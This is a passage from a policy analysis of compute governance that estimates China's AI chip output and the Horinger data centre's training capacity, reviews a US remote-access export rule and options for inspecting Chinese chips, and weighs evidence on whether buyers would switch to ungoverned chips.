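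AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese suppliers could make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, five times Epoch AI's estimate of 120,000 H100e. It divides 7 million units of memory by eight per chip and assumes that 70% of the finished chips work. AI Frontiers calls these units "dies", but the result is right only if they are complete stacks, each containing several dies. Epoch AI's figure is lower partly because it allows for production rising during the year and for the five-month delay, which together reduce its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Even 600,000 H100e would be less than 3% of Nvidia's output.

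Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the Ascend 970 in 2028, mostly by putting more silicon in each package. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* describes Huawei's plan to use its own high-bandwidth memory, starting with the Ascend 950PR, but Epoch AI now suspects that this chip's memory is closer to ordinary low-power memory.

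Huawei also connects more chips together to make up for each one being weaker. A system due at the end of 2026 joins 8,192 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, although chips that are far apart in it may communicate slowly. Huawei plans to stack layers of processing circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which would let it fit more transistors in each chip without better lithography.

### Why a small share can still matter

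Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, which would put Chinese output at 1.1 million H100e in 2026. That is about 4% of world sales if makers sell 30 million H100e in total. Even if every maker outside China fully obeyed a mandate, about 4% of new computing power would therefore be ungoverned, which is too much for a regime that needs 99% coverage.

Much of this computing power is concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and will have 141,000 in early 2028. Putting the current figure into the run-size formula, with 40% utilisation for 100 days, gives

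81,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is more than half of what Grok 4 took, and the site could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

Ascend chips may not reach 40% utilization. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) reports 30% on about 6,000 of them. At that rate, the run would total 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and failures and restarts would reduce it further. For another large Chinese cluster, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses a range of 40% to 75% for the share of time the chips make progress. With that range, the total here would be between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, at least 80 times the treaty limit.

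For export controls, a 4% share is tolerable and even a sign of success, because they are meant to keep China's total small. But a training cap that left out Horinger would not limit training worldwide.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have now trained several large models on Chinese hardware.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Work done on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascends | All stages of training |
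| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan, a delivery company | More than 50,000, type undisclosed | All stages of training |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | All stages of training |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Undisclosed | Pre-training |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | DeepSeek; a Huawei-led team did this work | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words. Post-training then adapts it for use and usually takes much less computation.

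The strongest evidence is LongCat-2.0, which Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls the largest model to complete full training on Chinese-made chips. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, the word or part of a word it processes. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the training data as more than 35 trillion tokens and reports that the run never had to go back to an earlier saved version. The standard approximation gives

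6 × 48 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

That is a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950. Cunningham infers that they were probably the older Ascend 910B or something similar, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. About 9,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done it in the same time, so Meituan needed five to six chips to replace each H100. Cunningham judges that the model performs well below the leading systems.

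DeepSeek has had more mixed results with Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on them, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen government announced the later post-training work in June 2026. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about five days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.

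Chinese chips are much better suited to running models than to training them (see also Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). Cunningham estimates that it takes three to five Ascend chips to match one Nvidia GB300 at answering users' requests, but eight to ten at training.

In another analysis, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. Still, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) finds that more Chinese developers are trying domestic chips for the earlier stages of training.

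A rival could do a more serious run if it gave the work enough priority. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider frontier-class, may have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. That figure is uncertain because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much training data it used. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do such a run in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. Huawei should make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026. But the whole project, including experiments, might need at least five times as much computing power as the final run.

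### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also use a large number of chips that are neither made in China nor located there. ChinaTalk estimates that they were renting 1.03 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. A regime should count these chips separately. A chip that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia belongs to a company that buys from Nvidia and operates under Malaysian law. The chip can carry a mechanism, inspectors can visit it, and the United States can refuse to supply its owner with newer ones.

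Until November 2026, American rules mostly controlled where chips went and not who used them remotely. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Their foreign subsidiaries count too. The rule also applies when a later transfer changes the chips' use, whoever holds them by then. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

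The threshold is a total score of 12 million on the export-control scale, or about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The threshold is low enough to stop anyone from renting a single cluster for a frontier run, but two and a half times too high to enforce the draft treaty's cap.

A customer could try to rent 700 H100s from each of many providers. A 10^26 FLOP run would take 42 such clusters 100 days, even if the links between them were good enough to keep utilisation at 40%. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, but each provider may see only its own part. A customer could also use front companies to evade the rule, which binds an exporter only on the basis of what it knows. Like the Chip Security Act, the rule seems to leave out chips that have never left the United States.

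The rule restricts rental but doesn't govern how the chips are used. The Commerce Department could instead grant licences on condition that the data centre meters usage or verifies workloads. China would get more computing power, but its developers would have less reason to move their work to Huawei's Ascend chips, which nobody outside China can monitor. Conditional licences would be better than refusal if the goal is to cap training, but not if it is export control.

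### Four ways to deal with Chinese-made chips

| Option | What China would have to agree to | What cheating would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal mechanisms | A jointly approved security design in every new AI chip, and foreign experts testing samples and checking production records | Unrecorded production, or chips with a secretly altered security processor |
| Inspection without chip features | Declaring large data centres and admitting inspectors or their recording equipment | Undeclared sites, chips moved between visits, or training disguised as ordinary use |
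| Limits on equipment and memory | Nothing | Front companies, memory hidden in other products, or machines sent on to a banned factory |
| Accepting and monitoring the remainder | Nothing, although voluntary disclosure would help | No rule to break, but possibly disguised sites and understated production |

Reciprocal mechanisms would come closest to bringing Chinese chips fully under hardware governance. Neither the United States nor China would trust a security processor that the other had designed alone. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, and Americans would be at least as suspicious of Huawei. The two countries could instead publish a common design, each make it at home, and let the other take apart samples of their chips. A security processor doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, so SMIC could probably make it.

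Sampling would be affordable. Testing one in 1,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips would destroy 1,500, at a cost of about $30 million if each is worth $20,000. Someone who wanted to do a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days would need about 7,800 altered Ascend 950DTs at 30% utilisation. The sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, since

1 − 0.999^7,800 ≈ 99.96%.

The calculation assumes that experts recognise an altered chip when they take it apart, and it covers only chips from declared production. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to compare SMIC's output of dies with CXMT's output of memory. But Beijing could tell both companies to falsify their records. As China replaces foreign parts, inspectors will also have fewer foreign suppliers' records to check them against. The number of foreign lithography machines in China would still give a rough upper limit on production.

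Reciprocity is also awkward for the other side, because China would expect equal access to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Those factories are mostly in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

Data-centre inspections that don't rely on features built into chips could start much sooner, because nobody would have to redesign a chip. Inspectors could count the chips, measure power use and install the data-fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, which is designed for governments that don't trust each other's processors. China and the United States would both have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that may also be used for military work.

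Outsiders can learn about a site without access to it. At Horinger, for example, Epoch AI estimates the site's size from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and assumptions about the chips. Blurred cooling fans and parked cars showed when one building had started operating. Ascends also make a secret site easier to spot because they draw more power. At 30% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would take Ascends equivalent to 39,000 H100s, which would draw about 82 megawatts at Horinger's ratio of power to computing power. The 29,000 H100s that could do the same run would draw about half as much. But satellite images can't show whether a building is training a model or answering users' requests, and they would probably miss a small cluster inside an ordinary office block.

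Limits on equipment and memory are already in force and have kept the number of ungoverned chips small. Their weakness is that they depend on other governments. AI Frontiers notes that Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell some older lithography machines to China, and that the controls don't cover equipment for bonding layers of silicon together, which Huawei needs for its plans after 2030. Enforcement has also failed at times. In 2024, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company.

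These limits also don't govern the chips China does make. They give China a reason to refuse inspections, because a government under an embargo has little to gain from helping its rivals count its chips. The United States could offer to relax some limits in return for inspections, but that would increase the number of Chinese chips before anyone knew whether the inspections worked.

Accepting that some chips will stay outside governance means regularly estimating how many there are and watching the largest sites. Some developers volunteer useful information. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascends for three days while they trained a model. A livestream helps outsiders check estimates of how well Chinese clusters work, though it doesn't prove what the chips were computing. The main danger is that outsiders notice something unexpected, such as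 a jump in manufacturing yields or a large hidden stockpile, only after a new model appears.

Limits on equipment and memory, combined with monitoring, are enough for export controls through 2028. A worldwide cap needs inspections from the start, because Horinger alone can breach it, and should add reciprocal mechanisms when they are ready. If designing those mechanisms takes up to four years, governments that begin in 2027 might have them just as Chinese output approaches Epoch AI's more threatening scenario for 2030.

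### The talks of autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI twice that autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

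US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

None of these accounts describes a commitment to declare chips, admit inspectors or build mechanisms into hardware. The incident channel could still be useful, because inspectors who found a discrepancy would need someone to call. In practice, though, the United States still relied on denying China access to chips. The rule on remote access came in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, and soon afterwards Congress was preparing to ban Blackwell sales to China.

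### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no factories that can make competitive AI chips, so they have to import, smuggle or rent them. About 8,000 chips reportedly reached Russia through an Indian company. If all were H100s in one place, they could do about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is a tenth of what Horinger could do, but enough to run or adapt almost any published model.

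For these countries, tracing exports and checking who rents chips matter more than a treaty on production. The new remote-access rule already covers their companies, because all three are under American arms embargoes. China could become their supplier, but it is unlikely to have many chips to spare while its own developers are short of them. If China's output grew as much as in the 2030 scenario, an agreement with China would also have to cover its chip exports.

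## Judging whether buyers will switch to ungoverned chips

If China eventually has chips to spare, buyers elsewhere could use them to avoid hardware governance. Opponents of mandates expect many to do so, because they would see governed chips as less private, less reliable or open to American control. Their purchases would then help rival makers develop better chips, and hardware governance would cover an even smaller share of chips.

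### Who makes the argument

In an August 2025 Nvidia blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer said that rushed legislation "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

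Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, predicts in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that they might consider more private. He calls foreign worries about American technology unfounded, so his argument doesn't require the mechanism to do any harm. Lobbyists at TechNet add that foreign governments may see remote checks on computers in their territory as a threat to their control over data.

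The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Flynn mentions governments that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives, but names no customer that has refused a chip because of tracking. Reber's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the American government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people bought it. But people who wanted encryption could easily get other products, some of them free, whereas someone who needs 10,000 AI chips has far fewer alternatives.

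Some of the evidence also concerns sales bans rather than hardware governance. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes a senator quoting Huang's claim from May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". A mechanism that lets sales continue might have the opposite effect.

Nvidia's position has changed. Reber objected to controls built into hardware but supported software that customers choose to run. Nvidia has since decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, and *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) presented it to the Senate as a tool against smuggling. The company apparently doesn't expect basic location checks to drive away many customers. But it was under heavy political pressure, so it may have accepted some lost sales to avoid stricter rules.

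### What a buyer compares

A buyer choosing between a governed and an ungoverned chip has to consider:

- the price of each unit of useful computing power, including electricity
- the cost of moving software, most of which developers wrote for Nvidia's CUDA platform
- supply, meaning whether the seller can deliver enough chips on time
- legal pressure, from export rules or the buyer's own government
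- distrust of the governance mechanism

Only the last of these supports the industry's argument. The others could make buyers switch even if no chip had a mechanism.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) provides figures for estimating how strong buyers' distrust would have to be for them to switch. It compares Huawei's Ascend 910C with the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China. On the reported specifications, the B30A would cost about $22,500 and provide 2.9 times as much computing power per dollar as the 910C.

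Suppose the B30A had a governance mechanism and the 910C didn't. The computing power of 1,000 B30As would cost $22.5 million from Nvidia or about $65 million from Huawei. The buyer would choose Huawei only if avoiding the mechanism were worth the extra $43 million, or 190% of the price of the governed chips. In general,

break-even penalty = (ungoverned price per unit ÷ governed price per unit) − 1.

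The 190% figure can be read as a risk of losing the chips. A buyer whose only fear was that someone would switch the chips off on the day they arrived would have to put the chance of that at about two in three. Most cloud companies are unlikely to be that worried. A defence ministry might be, because a leak or a shutdown in wartime could harm it far more than losing the chips would. The industry's argument is therefore much more plausible for military and intelligence buyers than for ordinary companies.

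The result depends heavily on which chips are compared and what work they do. The table adds Nvidia's weaker H20, priced at the middle of IFP's range of $10,000 to $13,000. IFP's figures imply a price of about $30,000 for the 910C. The last two rows compare a new B300 with used H100s at the resale prices given earlier. The H20 and B300 stand in for governed chips.

| Governed chip | Ungoverned alternative | What the buyer needs | Alternative's relative price per unit | Break-even penalty |
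|---|---|---|---|---|
| B30A | Ascend 910C | Computing power | 2.9 | 190% |
| H20 | Ascend 910C | Memory bandwidth | 3.2 | 220% |
| H20 | Ascend 910C | Computing power | 0.45 | None, as the 910C is already cheaper |
| B300 | Used H100 at $27,500 | Computing power | 1.6 | 60% |
| B300 | Retired H100 at $17,500 | Computing power | 1.02 | 2% |

These comparisons use peak performance and purchase price, so they overstate the 910C's value to buyers. If it achieved 30% utilisation against the B30A's 40%, the break-even penalty in the first row would rise from 190% to about 290%, before counting any spending on new software or extra electricity.

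The closest substitute for a new governed chip is therefore an old Nvidia chip. Even a buyer who only mildly distrusts governed chips could choose a retired H100, at least until extra demand pushed up the price. Because the H100 was already ungoverned, the sale would leave the ungoverned stock the same size but change who held the chip, which matters if the new owner is harder to monitor.

### What happened in China

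Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls shut it out, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Other estimates differ widely, including those from the research firm TrendForce and the investment bank Bernstein in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, so the fall may be weaker evidence than it looks that buyers can abandon Nvidia.

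| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | – | Not stated |
| Bernstein | 2024 | 66% | – | Not stated |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 40% | About 40% | Not stated |
| TrendForce | 2025 | 55% | 20% | Chips shipped |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | Chips shipped |
| Bernstein's forecast | 2026 | 8% | About 50% | Not stated |

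Subtracting 34% from 95% would be a mistake, since Huang may have meant revenue and IDC counts chips. Even one firm's figures can vary with how the market is defined. TrendForce's shipment data give Nvidia and AMD a combined 59% in 2025, but *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites TrendForce's estimate that all foreign suppliers had 34% of the AI server market that year.

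None of these estimates measures computing power. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 from Huawei. If Huawei's chips matched the average for its 2026 output, they would equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's would equal about 100,000 if they were all H20s, but 1.7 million if they were all B300s. The computing power Nvidia supplied could therefore be anywhere from about a third of Huawei's to five times as much.

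It isn't clear which chips IDC counted in the 678,000. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company's market share in China was zero, and Nvidia has said it sold no H200s there. If IDC included smuggled chips, its figures partly reflect how successful smugglers were.

### Three causes at once

American export limits are the simplest explanation for the fall in Nvidia's shipments, and TechNode attributes Nvidia's constrained supply to them. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% in a year, or about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei replaced no more than about half of what Nvidia lost. Other suppliers didn't necessarily win the rest from Nvidia. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, whereas one would expect unsold Nvidia chips there if buyers had simply changed their minds about Nvidia.

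**Beijing's purchasing guidance** also pushed buyers towards Chinese makers. IFP reports that regulators banned purchases of two reduced Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, in autumn 2025. The stated aim was to promote domestic chips, but IFP suggests that Beijing may also have wanted leverage to obtain the B30A. By the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Chinese officials were encouraging companies to buy from Huawei and its domestic competitors.

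**The H20 dispute** is the only one of the three that involves governance features. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. The regulator's notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor. The episode suggests that a proposed mandate can arouse suspicion, or give a government an excuse to express it, before any chip has the mechanism.

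The sales figures don't show the effect of the dispute alone, because three causes reduced Nvidia's sales over roughly the same period. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July, the summons came at the end of July, and the purchase ban followed within a few months. The ban may have reflected security fears, industrial policy or bargaining, and a company's compliance with it isn't evidence of what that company thought of the H20. AMD's chips don't provide a clean comparison either, because AMD also faced American licensing rules and Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers.

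The timing of the fall in Nvidia's shipments is weak evidence against the summons having had a large immediate effect. If IDC and TrendForce count chips in the same way, Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, 1 million in the second half and 678,000 in the first half of 2026. The larger fall came after the new year, at least five months after the summons. But a backlog of earlier orders could have hidden a quicker loss of interest among buyers.

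The very high black-market prices of Nvidia servers in China are more informative about private buyers. Companies willing to pay even part of that premium can't be very worried about backdoors in Nvidia's chips, although they might worry about a chip that reported its location to an American company.

Chinese buyers are still moving money away from Nvidia. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) links the latest shift to American scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China and tighter limits on remote access. This supports one part of the industry's argument, because money that might have paid for Nvidia chips abroad will go to makers outside any American mandate. But the reported cause is restricted access rather than distrust of a governance mechanism in the chips.

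Nvidia might not recover the Chinese market even if buyers there fully trusted its chips. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the Associated Press that China is unlikely to give up its goal of self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there. The industry's argument is therefore easier to test in countries without a large chip industry to protect.

### What buyers in third countries chose

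Huawei has made more offers than confirmed sales. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering small numbers of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not finalized any deals. Three thousand of those chips would have about as much computing power as 1,000 H100s.

The main Gulf buyers chose Nvidia. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, or about 175,000 H100e in total, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. These buyers accepted American oversight to get better chips, which counts against the industry's prediction that buyers will switch. But they were also under diplomatic pressure, and G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The conditions were also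 much weaker than a licence that could switch the chips off.

Announced deals are poor evidence that buyers are switching, because they may not reflect actual sales. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that the country would install Huawei's AI chips on a national scale. The minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Huawei plans to enter the South Korean market with its new 8,192-chip systems, according to Tom's Hardware, which could become an important test of whether buyers will switch. South Korea is an American ally whose companies can buy Nvidia chips, so lack of access would be a much weaker explanation for large repeat orders there than for orders in China.

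New American export rules are likely to hide any effect of distrust on chip purchases in Southeast Asia for a while. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that Nvidia is holding back servers while it works out how to comply. If a Malaysian company turned to Huawei now, the reason might be the delay rather than distrust.

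Southeast Asian companies may also accept tracking without liking it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if Fleet Intelligence would help get customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". He complained that the licence rule could slow sales to honest customers and vilify the whole region.

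### Would tracking open more markets?

Rudometkin's willingness to accept tracking in exchange for approval is consistent with the Center for AI Safety's argument in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. The group argues that location checks would let American officials safely approve more sales. Without them, it says, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. If tracking put off buyers who made up 10% of a country's demand, the remaining buyers would have to order about 11% more under easier licensing for American makers to sell as much there.

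This works only if officials make licences easier to get. In November 2026 buyers in Malaysia faced a new licence requirement and Nvidia's tracking requirement in the same month, and nobody publicly promised that meeting one would ease the other. If that continues, buyers will see tracking as one more burden, and the industry's prediction will be more plausible.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, responds to privacy fears by pointing out that chip operators already monitor power use and temperature, which can reveal more about their work than a check that a chip is within a 50-mile radius. It adds that companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That should reassure many commercial customers, but it is less reassuring to a foreign government, which may worry that American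 law could force Nvidia to hand over more data or add new functions later.

### Would there be enough ungoverned chips?

IFP's main reply to those who fear losing sales to Huawei is that Huawei can't make enough chips. Countries other than the United States and China receive about 18% of new AI computing power, or 5.4 million H100e if makers sell 30 million in 2026. If a tenth of that demand moved to Huawei, the company would have to supply 540,000 H100e, about 61% of its likely output this year, and Chinese customers already want those chips.

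As long as Huawei's output is fixed, each Ascend chip sold in Malaysia leaves one fewer for China. Nvidia could sell the chip the Malaysian buyer turned down to someone else, because demand for its chips also exceeds supply. Switching would then change where the ungoverned chips are, but not the share of chips governed worldwide. It could still hurt a governance regime that depends on Malaysia's cooperation, or help a Malaysian buyer that wants to avoid inspection.

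Extra revenue would help Huawei expand, but memory and manufacturing equipment limit its output more than money does. The argument that Huawei can't make enough chips for buyers to switch is therefore convincing for the next few years. It could be much weaker by 2030 if Huawei's output grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. The June version of the Chip Security Act could make stronger mechanisms compulsory at about the same time, so buyers might get a real alternative when American chips gain the features they distrust most.

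### Signs of a real shift

The most useful evidence would come from buyers who could easily get governed chips and chose ungoverned ones anyway. Governments could look for:

- repeat orders for Huawei chips, delivered and in use, from buyers with ready access to Nvidia's
- buyers paying more per unit of useful computing power to avoid a mechanism
- used chips without tracking selling for more than identical chips with it
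- public tenders that exclude chips with remote checks
- developers moving regular training work, and not just a demonstration, to ungoverned chips
- a rising ungoverned share of computing power outside China

Any of these signs could have another cause. A tender might exclude American chips to protect a local supplier, and a used chip without tracking might sell for more because a smuggler wants it. A price difference between otherwise identical chips would be especially useful in countries with little smuggling, where it would measure distrust directly.

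Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to other foreign customers buying the same chips, so once it takes effect, researchers could compare how the two groups' orders change. The comparison would work best in Europe or Japan, where the new licence rule for Southeast Asia and Brazil won't distort the result. If neoclouds' orders fell by 10% while other customers' orders held steady, that would be the first good evidence that tracking itself drives buyers away. If both groups kept buying at the same pace, the industry's argument would look weak for location checks, though it could still hold for mechanisms that can switch a chip off.
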